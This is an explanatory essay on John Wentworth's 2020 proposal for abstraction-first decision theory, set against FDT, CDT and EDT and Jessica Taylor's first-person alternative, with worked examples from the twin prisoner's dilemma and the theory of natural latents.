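# Abstraction-First Decision Theory: John Wentworth's 2020 Proposal and Jessica Taylor's First-Person Alternative

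## The post, its author and the problem of deciding alongside a copy of oneself

Abstraction-first decision theory is a proposal about how to reason when an agent shares its world with copies of itself. John Wentworth introduced it in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, a short post on the forum LessWrong dated 29 April 2020. Decision theory studies what an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. Wentworth began instead by asking when a piece of running code can accurately be described as an agent, and suggested that two running copies of one program may fit that description only as a pair. In the leading comment on the post, Jessica Taylor proposed starting from the chooser's own point of view instead of an outside observer's.

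Wentworth was then working on abstraction, which concerns what one can leave out of a description of a system and still make predictions with it. The post belongs with the research in *Abstraction 2020*, a series supported by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and aimed at a theory of abstraction for agents that are part of their own world. In episode *15* (2022) of AXRP, a podcast on AI alignment, the host introduced him as an independent researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction. Taylor had earlier worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the theory below comes from, and in 2020 was writing about how free will and choice could fit with physics.

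### Agents inside their own world

In most models of rational choice, the agent is outside the environment it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game takes in button presses and outputs pixels, so Alexei can treat it as a function and play well by finding the input with the best output. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he doesn't have to think about himself because he is not part of it.

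Emmy, their other character, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. As an embedded agent, she is made of the same stuff as everything else. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and that world may contain other things very like her. The standard way to choose is to compute arg max *f*(*a*), the action *a* for which some function *f* gives the highest score. Emmy has no such function, because her action is itself a fact about the environment and only one action ever happens.

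The difficulty appears when one tries to write down the reasoning behind a choice. Suppose Emmy can read her own code and works out that she will not take action *A*. Then *P*(*A*) = 0, and the probability of any result *B* given *A* is *P*(*A* and *B*)/*P*(*A*), or 0/0, which is undefined. She therefore cannot work out how good *A* would have been. This is a counterfactual question, meaning one about what would have happened had something been different.

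An agent that reasons by proof instead of probability can fail in a stranger way. In the "five-and-ten problem", an agent that wants only money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that $5 does better, and otherwise takes the $10. If the program found a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0", it would take the $5. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. So a proof of the sentence would make it true, and by Löb's theorem, if one can prove that implication, one can prove the sentence itself. Given enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

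A little randomness does not reliably help. An agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits will expect turning right to go badly, because it would have to be broken to do it. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that the correct answer looks so easy to a reader because whoever states the problem has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole in it. Demski and Garrabrant consider that division most of the work of solving the problem.

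### Two copies and one dilemma

When an agent has copies, several parts of the world could each be modeled as an agent, and it is unclear how many of them to treat as one. Wentworth's starting case has two instances (running copies) of the same program in the same environment. The outcome depends on what both do, and both know the whole setup. The usual example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which each instance cooperates or defects without communicating with the other. The payoffs below are for the instance named in the left column.

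| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| This instance cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| This instance defects | 5 | 1 |

The two instances run the same code on the same input, so barring a malfunction they will do the same thing. They will get 3 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect, so cooperation is better. Decision theorists say that defection dominates because, with the other's act held fixed, it yields 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But the outcomes worth 5 and 0 cannot occur here, because they require the instances to act differently.

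Both arguments are valid, but they differ in what they hold fixed. The three main decision theories are roughly three views on what to hold fixed.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by its effects. The other instance is in a separate room and this one's act has no influence on it, so under CDT the probability *q* that the other cooperates is the same for both acts. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), which is larger by 1 + *q*. CDT therefore recommends defection whatever the value of *q*, and both copies follow it and get 1 each.

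Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by the outcome one should expect on learning that one had done it. Let *p* be the probability that the other instance does the same as this one. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*p* and defecting *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent. For exact copies *p* is close to 1, so EDT recommends cooperating. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) bases a model of embedded learning agents on a version of EDT, partly because conditional probabilities allow forms of cooperation that causal reasoning rules out.

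Wentworth's post responds to functional decision theory (FDT). In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) hold that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet nobody computing 6288 + 1048 imagines one showing 7336 and the other something else. In the formal version, an agent has a graph of what depends on what. A CDT agent imagines changing the node for its own physical act, and only the effects of that act change with it. An FDT agent imagines changing a node further back, the output of the function it is computing, and both twins' acts follow from that node. The agent therefore compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and FDT recommends cooperation.

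EDT and FDT agree about the twins, but Yudkowsky and Soares separate them with an imaginary lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so EDT (at least in its simple form) advises against it. The lesion does not compute anyone's decision, so under FDT the agent holds the lesion fixed when imagining a different choice, and may as well smoke. EDT also has the 0/0 problem, because an agent certain that it will defect cannot work out the value of cooperating.

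FDT is also incomplete. If a function outputs "defect", supposing that it outputs "cooperate" means supposing that mathematics is different. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, but they regard the difficulty as technical because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. Levinstein and Soares (2020) add in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full theory needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are, because twins that are only nearly identical are otherwise hard to handle.

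### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. His main complaint is that FDT tells agents to weigh things they can no longer change. Suppose someone is being blackmailed and can avoid ruin by paying a dollar. FDT advises refusing, because people disposed to refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once the threat has been made.

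The best reply from FDT's defenders concerns how the agent came to face the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even a CDT agent, given the chance beforehand, would bind itself to the choice FDT recommends in cases of this kind. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. A LessWrong commenter called dxu, whom a reader quotes to Schwarz, makes the case differently, saying that in some problems the outcome depends on what an agent would do in a situation that never occurs.

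Suppose a blackmail victim loses 1 by paying and 4 by being exposed, and the blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay, predicting correctly 95 percent of the time. People who always pay lose 0.95 on average. People who always refuse receive threats 5 percent of the time and lose 0.2 on average. But once someone has received a threat, they lose 1 by paying and 4 by refusing. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better as a population, but denies that this is the right test. He would compare the theories across decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, though he concedes that he cannot prove his test is better.

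The objection is weaker in the twins case. FDT requires a blackmail victim to choose without giving special weight to having seen the letter. A twin hasn't seen what the other did, so nothing she has observed counts against cooperating. Schwarz still thinks she should defect because the other's act is outside her control, but that dispute is only about whether to treat the act as fixed.

He also suggests getting cooperation by building agents that care about each other. If each instance values the other's payoff as much as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 5. Cooperation then dominates, so CDT recommends it. This seems sound as engineering advice, but it does not settle what two selfish copies should do, because it replaces them with different agents.

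Schwarz's more technical worry is that nobody has a good model of supposing a mathematical falsehood, and that probabilities revised on such a supposition may stop obeying the laws of probability. Although Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, he argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that one can keep the laws intact by separating the logical terms the agent uses from those the theorist uses. He also argues that the problem arises only for an agent certain which algorithm it runs. An agent that lacks this certainty, like most humans, can ask what would happen if "my algorithm, whichever it is" gave a different answer, and that supposition is not impossible. Wentworth's two instances have full knowledge of their set-up, so the problem does arise for them.

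### From copies to abstraction

Before he wrote about the twins, Wentworth had claimed in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. He used "abstraction" to mean throwing away information about a system while keeping enough to predict some aspects of it reliably. A physicist can ignore the individual particles in a gas, keep their number and average energy, and still predict the pressure. Similarly, people can find their way to Times Square with a street map of New York that omits the potholes.

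Embedded agents need abstraction because they are smaller than the world they model. Emmy's picture of the world has to fit inside Emmy, so it must leave things out, and she needs to know which questions it can still answer. To make decisions, she also has to be able to find herself in the picture and use it to work out what would happen if her own computation came out differently, and her answers have to match what would happen in the world. Wentworth presented this as the intuition behind a research programme and did not try to prove it. It is unclear whether the easy cases will help with the hard ones. His example of a hard case is a traffic map that sends every driver down the same clear road and thereby fills it. He expected a theory of ordinary maps to supply the rules for maps of this kind. One early commenter was more doubtful and suspected that self-reference might change what sort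 of thing a belief has to be.

Wentworth had written that how an agent should handle copies of itself was a question for decision theory that could wait until a theory of abstraction existed. He returned to the question in the April 2020 post, before that theory was finished.

He saw in this a possible way around the dispute over what to hold fixed. Demski and Garrabrant had asked whether one of two identical robots should act as if it were steering both, and noted that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". FDT draws that boundary with a norm, a rule about how a rational agent ought to choose. Wentworth suspected a path to a similar conclusion "motivated not prescriptively, but descriptively". Calling running code an agent is already an abstraction, since the description drops the loops and the arithmetic and keeps only the claim that the output maximizes something.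 Roughly, such a description is inaccurate if the details it drops still carry information about other parts of the world. Perhaps, then, a boundary around one instance gives an inaccurate description and a boundary around both gives an accurate one. The open question is whether one can reach "choose for both" by asking which descriptions are accurate, without first saying what an agent ought to do.

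## When two copies of a program count as one agent

In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, Wentworth explains that for an abstraction to be valid, the parts of the low-level model have to be independent of each other given the values in the high-level model. If they aren't, the abstraction leaks. His example is an astronomer who predicts the path of the Sun by treating every other star as a single point with a mass, a position and a momentum. The plasma inside those stars is always churning, but once she knows these values, she can learn almost nothing about the churning inside one star from the churning inside another.

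### The test for a valid abstraction

Wentworth had worked out the condition in an earlier post, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. Take some part of the world with low-level state *X*, a summary *f*(*X*), and any set of things *Y* that are far away from it. The summary has to keep everything in *X* that bears on *Y*:

*P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*)) = *P*(*Y* | *X*)

In other words, someone who knows only the summary can predict *Y* as well as someone who knows every detail. Whoever builds the model decides which variables count as near and which as "far away", and the distance need not be spatial. The condition applies only to the far-away variables. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor matter to the neighbouring wires, but a few microns away all that matters is which numbers went in and came out.

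Now take two parts that are far from each other, with low-level states *X*₁ and *X*₂ and summaries *H*₁ and *H*₂. If the condition holds in both directions, a little algebra gives

*P*(*X*₂ | *X*₁) = *P*(*H*₂ | *H*₁) × *P*(*X*₂ | *H*₂)

The left side is the direct inference from the details of part 1 to the details of part 2. The right side makes the same inference through the summaries, which Wentworth described in the comments on his post as a three-step calculation. For example, an astronomer with detailed data on star 1 works out its mass, position and momentum, uses the high-level model to predict the same quantities for star 2, and then updates her picture of star 2's interior to fit. She should end up with the same beliefs as if she had reasoned directly from one interior to the other. If flares on star 1 improved her forecast of flares on star 2 even after she had allowed for the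 masses and positions, the summaries would have left out relevant information and the point-mass abstraction would have failed.

One commenter doubted that abstractions need this much independence, and asked why two stars ten light-years away that happen to be identical should spoil a calculation of the Sun's path. Wentworth replied that they wouldn't, because two stars may match by accident, just as two dice sometimes land on the same number. He said an abstraction breaks down only when the details are systematically correlated, given what one already knows about them. He added that the Sun's path is a single question, while a useful abstraction has to answer a whole class of questions, such as all those about how the stars move while they stay far apart.

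The distinction between coincidence and correlation is clear enough, but it makes the condition very strict. For instance, stars born from the same gas cloud have similar chemical compositions, so the chemistry of one is evidence about the chemistry of the others, even for someone who knows all their masses. Strictly speaking, the point-mass abstraction leaks for these stars, but it can still be used to calculate their orbits correctly. Wentworth would presumably say that the abstraction is valid for questions about motion and invalid for questions about chemistry, since he holds that every abstraction has a set of questions it can be used to answer. But then a leak does harm only if someone needs to answer a question for which it makes the abstraction invalid.

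### From one instance to two

The argument about copies applies this test to running code. Describing a program as a maximizer (an agent abstraction) keeps only its functional behaviour, which is the output it gives for each input, and drops how it computes that output. Two instances of one program compute their outputs in the same way, so the details dropped from the first are also details of the second. A boundary around only one instance therefore gives a leaky abstraction.

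Wentworth gives no numbers, but a small example (not his) shows what information leaks. Suppose a program picks the option with the highest payoff. It might sort its list of options and take the top entry, or scan the list once and remember the best option so far. Both methods give the same output on every input, and an observer who knows only that the program maximizes payoff considers them equally likely.

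She opens instance 1 and finds that it sorts. The direct route makes her certain that instance 2 sorts too. On the three-step route, she notes that instance 1 maximizes payoff, infers that instance 2 does too, and still gives a probability of 1/2 that instance 2 sorts. The abstraction has lost one bit, the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

If she draws the boundary around both instances, no separate component is left for the details to correlate with. Wentworth puts the source code inside the boundary too, as he must, because the file on disk also reveals the method. A printout of the code would reveal it as well, so by the same reasoning it belongs inside the boundary, but it seems odd for an agent to include a printout. One could exempt the printout from the condition by declaring it "near", but one could do the same with the other instance,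 and then the test would no longer apply to the pair.

Drawing a wider boundary is also not enough to make an agent. Wentworth notes that one can't circle all the instances of some random script and declare that they maximize something. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two instances that both defect get a total of 2 when they could have had 6, so they aren't maximizing their total payoff. The argument therefore doesn't show that two instances of a program will or should cooperate. At most it shows that if there is an agent that maximizes the total payoff, that agent is the pair, and it cooperates.

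How much an observer learns about one instance by examining the other depends on what she already knows. If she has read the source code, she is already certain about both and learns nothing. Wentworth's two instances know their whole setup, which presumably includes the code. He says his argument treats the structure of the code as a variable, and he suggests imagining two organisms of one species instead, because the genome of one contains information about the genome of the other. That works for a biologist who has sequenced neither, but it is less clear whose uncertainty is at issue when the instances themselves know the code.

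A boundary around one instance also passes a causal version of the test. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth distinguishes causal relevance from predictive relevance, the kind used so far. Under the causal version, a summary must be good enough to work out what would happen far away if someone changed *X*. For example, someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan just to reach the highway by noon, because every route that does so has the same effect on the rest of the trip.

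Suppose an engineer switches instance 1's method from sorting to scanning without touching the source file. Instance 2 carries on as before, and the observer's probability that it sorts is 1/2 whichever method the engineer installs, so no information leaks from instance 1. Wentworth also considers requiring the predictive and causal versions together, and a boundary around one instance would fail that test. But he writes that predictive relevance is the key to prediction and causal relevance the key to planning, and a theory of choice seems to need the causal version. He could answer that an agent, in choosing, changes something about the shared code and so changes both instances. But that is very close to FDT's view of what to hold fixed, which the argument was meant to avoid assuming.

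### Replacing "optimal" with "valid"

Wentworth admitted that the argument had serious gaps, but he thought it worth pursuing because it would replace the question "is my decision process optimal?" with "is this agent abstraction valid?" The task would then be to make the abstraction valid in more situations, rather than to make the system perform optimally in more situations. He considered this an advance because, when copies are involved, people disagree about what "optimal" means, depending on what they hold fixed.

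Wentworth acknowledges that an abstraction-first theory still needs a notion of optimality at the start, because the definition of the agent abstraction has to include one. Someone must decide what the agent maximizes and over which options. In the twin dilemma with the usual payoffs, the choice of options makes little difference, since mutual cooperation gives the highest total in any case. But if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, a pair that could choose any combination would do best with one cooperating and one defecting, for a total of 7 instead of 6. Two instances with the same code and input can't do that, but one has to look at the code to see this, because drawing a boundary around both doesn't rule the option out.

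Wentworth also hoped that the approach would fit an account of what makes a map correct. Like the street map without potholes, a New York subway map is in some important sense correct, although it leaves out much that would help with predictions. Standards based on predictive power or compression handle such maps badly because they favor keeping all the available information. Independence given the summaries is a better standard because it allows a map to be correct as long as what it omits about one part of the city has no bearing on distant parts. This seems the more secure of the two gains, since it doesn't depend on the argument about copies.

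He thought the same condition would explain why an agent might choose at random, since randomness may make the details of one instance independent of those of another. The sorting example suggests that this works only in special cases. If each instance has its own private random bits, an observer who opens instance 1 sees its bits and its method. She learns nothing about instance 2 from the bits, but she still learns from the method that instance 2 sorts, so the leak is still one bit. More generally, if she can read the shared code *C* off either instance, the leak is at least *H*(*C* | summaries), the number of bits of uncertainty about the code that remain once she knows the summaries. Private randomness doesn't reduce this minimum.

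Randomness helps if it settles details that the instances would otherwise share. If each instance tossed its own coin to decide whether to sort or scan, the observer could learn nothing about instance 2's method from instance 1's. Both would still contain the same coin-tossing routine, however, so if she is unsure how that routine works, she could still learn about one instance from the other. If the instances instead tossed coins to decide whether to cooperate, they would act independently and average 2.25 each (the mean of 3, 0, 5 and 1), which is less than the 3 each gets when both cooperate, and they would still share the coin-tossing code.

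### Where an agent ends

Wentworth used the same idea of abstraction to say where an agent stops and its environment begins. There is no sharp line between them at the level of particles, though most models of choice assume one, often called a Cartesian boundary. He suggests that the boundary appears in the high-level model, when one divides the world into the system, the things far away from it, and the noisy stretch in between, such as air and cables. The noise wipes out most low-level detail in both directions. The system's output is the information about it that still matters far away, and its input is the information about the environment that still matters to the system. For example, a short Python script that sets *x* to 12 and prints 5*x* + 3 outputs 63, which is all a user normally sees. If the user could also detect the voltages in single transistors, the abstraction would be leaking.

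An agent can therefore be unsure of its own inputs, because an input in this sense is a summary of the environment, and the noise may garble it before any data reaches the agent. The agent's boundary also becomes somewhat flexible. Placing the edge of a person at the eye or at the optic nerve gives much the same high-level model, because both carry similar information about distant things.

This works well for a single program, but noise does not separate copies in the same way. A reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* was puzzled by row hammer, a fault in memory chips in which repeatedly accessing one row of cells disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows and flips bits there. That leak passes through the hardware, so more distance between the rows would stop it. The correlation between two instances comes instead from the file they both started from. The observer in the sorting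 example would still gain her one bit even if the instances were in different galaxies. Looking for noise between the instances therefore gives each its own boundary, while looking for independence puts a single boundary around both.

In a later discussion of predictive processing, the theory that brains work by reducing the mismatch between their predictions and the world, Wentworth suggested that an agent might work to keep its own boundary valid. In an abstraction-based decision theory, he wrote, success would mean that the system "abstracts into a utility-maximizing agent", not just that it gets as much utility as possible. It would choose actions both to get utility and to keep that description true. He expected this second aim to explain why an agent would act as though it were deciding for simulations of itself. It is hard to see how this would work for the twins, because they share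 their code whether they cooperate or defect. An instance would have to rewrite itself to make the boundary around it valid.

### Natural latents

Five years after the post, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, set out stricter conditions for a good summary. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a die. A latent Λ is natural over two things *X*₁ and *X*₂ if it meets two conditions:

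- Mediation: *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: one can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the molecules in distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. The bias of a die also approximately meets both conditions for the first 500 and the last 500 of 1,000 rolls.

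Mediation is close to the 2020 definition, but by itself it permits summaries that keep far too much information. For example, *X*₁ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, because someone who knows *X*₁ can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. Redundancy excludes this summary, since one can't usually reconstruct all of *X*₁ from *X*₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Roughly, if one can learn some fact from each part alone, the parts share that fact, and a mediator must contain everything they share. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, and any two natural latents over the same things contain the same information.

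The theorem also holds approximately. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

The new conditions also change what a summary describes. A natural latent is something two things have in common, which makes the idea better suited to copies. In the 2020 example, each star had its own summary. The mass of one star can't be inferred from another star, so the masses fail the redundancy condition and are not a natural latent between the stars.

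The paper's examples are gases, dice and random processes, but its conditions are easy to apply to programs. Two things have an exact natural latent when they always agree on some quantity and are independent given its value. An observer can recover a program's code from either of two running instances, so the code meets the redundancy condition. If she knows their common input, and any remaining differences come from private random bits or hardware noise, then the instances are independent given the code, which therefore meets the mediation condition too. If she doesn't know the input, she has to add it to the latent, because it leaves matching traces in both instances. Shared source code is therefore a natural latent, except for parts such as comments, which compilation usually removes.

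Functional behaviour meets the redundancy condition, since the observer can work it out from either instance, but it fails the mediation condition because it leaves open whether the program sorts or scans. An agent abstraction keeps only some of what the instances have in common.

Another way to stop the leak is to keep a boundary around each instance and add the code to the summary. The high-level description would then be "this runs program *C*, which maximizes payoff" instead of "this maximizes payoff", and there would still be two agents. Wentworth could fairly reply that this is no longer a pure agent abstraction, because it includes more than functional behaviour. But his definition of validity gives no reason to prefer a larger boundary to a larger summary, so the leak alone does not establish that the two instances are a single agent.

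## Does the shared code matter to the choice?

The payoffs in the twin prisoner's dilemma depend on whether each instance cooperates or defects, not on whether the program sorts its options or scans them. In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, Wentworth lists this first among the "glaring" problems with his own argument. A boundary around one instance leaks information about internal details, but an agent that cares only about the outcome has no obvious reason to care about those details. When a commenter asked what the worry was, he explained that the one-instance model gives wrong answers to questions about how the calculations inside the two instances correlate. Neither instance needs to answer those questions to get a good payoff.

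Discarded details don't affect the outcome in Wentworth's dilemma, but they can in other cases. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others, and ask whether a model that leaves out the transistors can account for this. If such an agent has copies, the leak could matter. Suppose that sorting produces more heat than scanning, and that two instances share a cooling system that fails only if both sort. An observer who considers the methods equally likely and treats the instances as unconnected puts the chance of failure at 1/4. Since both instances use the same method, the chance is 1/2.

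### An agent that doesn't know what it will do

Wentworth tentatively replies by treating the agent's functional behaviour as unknown to the agent. If an instance doesn't know what it or its twin will do, it is useful to know that they run the same code, because their outputs will then match. The shared details would therefore bear on the outcome.

He wants the agent to be ignorant in this way because of a problem called diagonalization. If a program predicts its own output and then does the opposite, such as defecting when it predicts that it will cooperate, its prediction is always wrong. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will read the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. They also point out that standard Bayesian reasoning gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knows its own code would also know its own action.

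Most agents don't try to contradict themselves, and a program that always defects can consistently know that it does. But then it faces the 0/0 problem and can't work out what cooperating would have been worth. If an agent reliably acts as predicted, a good predictor can also steer it by choosing which prediction to announce.

Wentworth called his reply "hand-wavy" and said he wasn't really satisfied with it. He wanted to keep logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, out of the theory until much later. For instance, the definition of pi settles whether its googolth digit is odd or even, but GreaterWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* suggests that a person who hasn't calculated the digit should intuitively give each answer a probability of 0.5. Wentworth suspected that he could postpone the subject by changing what it means to suppose a different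 choice. The theorist would explicitly discard the information about the agent's behaviour and substitute other information. He hadn't worked this out, and he admitted that the whole approach looked promising "largely on the basis of pattern-matching".

The idea might lead to choosing for both instances because their outputs are the same. If a theorist erases the output of instance 1 but leaves that of instance 2 in the model, anyone who knows that the two are the same can recover the erased output. The theorist therefore has to erase both to remove the information. However, erasing both doesn't settle whether the theorist should then write "cooperate" in both places or in only one.

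### Why it matters what the agent is unsure about

A calculation (not Wentworth's) shows what his reply depends on. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before and an instance initially assigns probability 1/2 to its twin cooperating.

| What the instance believes about the two outputs | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 1.5 | 3 |
| They must match | 3 | 1 |

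If the outputs are independent, cooperating yields 3 or 0 and defecting yields 5 or 1, with equal probability in each case. If the outputs must match, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. Before the instance considers its own act, the twin's probability of cooperating is the same in both rows. The rows differ only in how much evidence the instance's act gives about the twin's, and this difference changes the recommendation from defecting to cooperating.

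Soares and Fallenstein make the same comparison with slightly different payoffs. They add that cooperating seems prudent even if the opponent does the same thing only 90 percent of the time. For the payoffs used here, the threshold is about 71 percent.

These calculations don't depend on sorting or scanning. An instance only needs to know that both programs compute the same function, which is a fact about functional behaviour. A high-level model with two separate agents could include that fact as a link between them. Wentworth's condition for a valid abstraction rules out only correlations that remain once one knows the summaries, and this correlation is between the summaries themselves. So the correlation that makes cooperation worthwhile isn't a leak, and it gives no reason to draw the boundary around both instances.

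It also matters why the agent is unsure about its own behaviour. Suppose the shared program cooperates, but each instance has an independent 1 percent chance of a hardware fault that flips its output. If an instance defects, that is evidence of a fault in its own hardware but not in its twin's, so the twin still has a 99 percent chance of cooperating. Given these beliefs, the expected payoff is 4.96 for defecting and 2.97 for cooperating.

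Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar trap for agents that learn by occasionally acting at random. In their example, such an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A single random theft might go well for the agent, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or might not think it worth punishing. But if the agent stole routinely, the interviewer would see that it was unreliable. The outcome of a random theft is therefore a bad guide to how a policy of stealing would turn out.

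Wentworth's reply therefore requires the instance to be unsure what the shared program will output, not just whether its hardware will work. Since the instance knows the program and the input, this is logical uncertainty, which Wentworth had hoped to leave until later.

Even with the right kind of ignorance, the instance seems to be doing ordinary evidential reasoning, which favors cooperation without any theory of abstraction. Ideally the theory would add something, because evidential reasoning can go badly wrong. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a trading agent believes there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there will be a scandal. The researcher then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is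 a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains this whole arrangement.

An agent following EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, even though paying doesn't prevent a scandal. Agents disposed to pay lose $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for agents disposed to refuse.

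Shared code might distinguish the twin from the scandal. A boundary drawn around every copy of the agent's program includes the twin but not the scandal, because the scandal doesn't involve running that program. If an agent used this boundary to decide which correlations to act on, the theory would add something to EDT. But FDT already separates the two cases by holding the scandal fixed and letting the twin's act vary. It would also still be unclear why a leak in a description should determine which correlations count when making a choice.

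### The exchange about logical uncertainty

One commenter thought that Wentworth couldn't keep logical uncertainty out of his proposal, and quoted a LessWrong post in support, Manfred's *Limited agents need approximate induction* (2015). Manfred describes an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of several chutes. The machine's design and the laws of physics determine which chute, but the calculation is too hard for the computer at hand. The computer could instead use a simplified folk physics to give each chute a probability. Manfred suggests that this is already a method for dealing with logical uncertainty, and the commenter thought the same of predicting with abstractions in general.

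Wentworth replied that people mostly use abstraction when a summary is all they have. Someone who is told that there is a tree over there doesn't know its type or size. When Wentworth runs a Python script, he doesn't know what happens in the transistors, and he couldn't work it out by thinking longer because he doesn't know how the processor is designed.

The commenter accepted these examples but said that a little logical uncertainty comes in whenever a model leaves out more information than it logically has to, as when someone models people as agents despite knowing details that contradict the model. The uncertainty can be called logical if the person knew the details and ignored them, or statistical if they never knew them. Either way, the model is the same and has the same benefits for planning and for thinking about counterfactuals. Wentworth denied that there was any contradictory information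 to throw away, because in his view an agent model is valid for some questions and not for others.

Wentworth's answer seems right for an outside observer. Someone can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it is trying to win, and not use that assumption to predict how much memory it will need. But the answer works less well for the twins. They know the code and the input, which determine their output, so any uncertainty they have about it is logical by definition. They can't set aside the question of what the program will output as one the agent model isn't meant for, because that is what they have to decide.

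Manfred points out that the commenter's side has a difficulty too. The probabilities from one simplified model don't include the uncertainty about whether to use that model or another. If a twin's model of itself gave cooperation a probability of 1/2, the twin would still need to know how far to trust the model.

### Unrelated programs that behave alike

Wentworth's other main worry was about two programs that compute the same function through convergent evolution, without any correlation in their internal structure. Suppose two programmers who have never met each write a program for the dilemma, one that sorts and one that scans, and the programs happen to give the same output for every input. An observer who already knows how both programs behave learns nothing about one program's method by reading the other's code. A boundary around either program therefore doesn't leak, and the boundary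 argument gives no reason to treat them as a single agent.

FDT may well treat them as one. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an FDT agent imagines every implementation of a function changing together. The strangers' programs are then linked as closely as two copies would be, and both should cooperate. An FDT supporter could avoid this by identifying an agent with its particular algorithm instead of the function it computes, but would then have to say how similar two algorithms must be to count as the same.

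The example is also a problem for Wentworth's reply to the relevance objection. If each program has the information that their outputs will match, cooperating is again worth 3 and defecting 1. An agent that infers the other's act from its own will therefore cooperate with the stranger, even though they share no code and there is no leak.

Wentworth deferred to Abram Demski on this problem. According to Wentworth, Demski had argued that a decision theory for embedded agents should deal with agents whose behaviour correlates for a reason, not necessarily agents that just happen to have the same code. Demski and Garrabrant mention a related idea, that an agent has complete "logical control" over exact copies of itself and much less over similar agents, but they leave open how this would work.

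One might ask for a reason why two programs' outputs match, because they can match by luck. Suppose one program always cooperates, whatever the payoffs, and it meets another that weighs the payoffs and is about to cooperate. If the second program defected instead, the first would still cooperate and the second would get 5 instead of 3, so the match gives the second program no reason to cooperate.

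This agrees with Wentworth's point about identical stars, that an abstraction breaks down only when the correlation is systematic. But two programs' outputs can be systematically correlated even if the programs share no code. Calculators from rival manufacturers give the same sum because only one answer is correct, even if their circuits differ. Similarly, two unrelated programs might both cooperate because each has correctly worked out what to do. Under Demski's criterion, this correlation would presumably matter, but under the boundary argument the programs would still be treated separately.

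The criterion is harder to accept for accidental duplicates. If a random process produced the same code twice, and both instances knew it, their outputs would still have to match on the same input, so it is hard to see why the code's history should matter to them. The criterion seems more useful for an agent that has only seen another behave like itself in the past and has to judge whether it will continue to.

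### Whether a description can recommend anything

Even if these problems were solved and there were a reliable test for accurate descriptions of agents, the test might not determine what the twins should do. "These two will both defect" is accurate if they defect, and "these two maximize their total payoff" is accurate if they cooperate. Demski and Garrabrant observe that when a map is part of the world it describes, different maps create different worlds. In their example, road builders make every map false, whereas the twins can make either description true by acting on it. The twins' only reason to prefer the second description is that cooperating gives them a payoff of 3 instead of 1.

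Wentworth's theory fixes a notion of optimality at the start, so the recommendation comes from that notion. The validity test only checks whether the twins have followed the recommendation.

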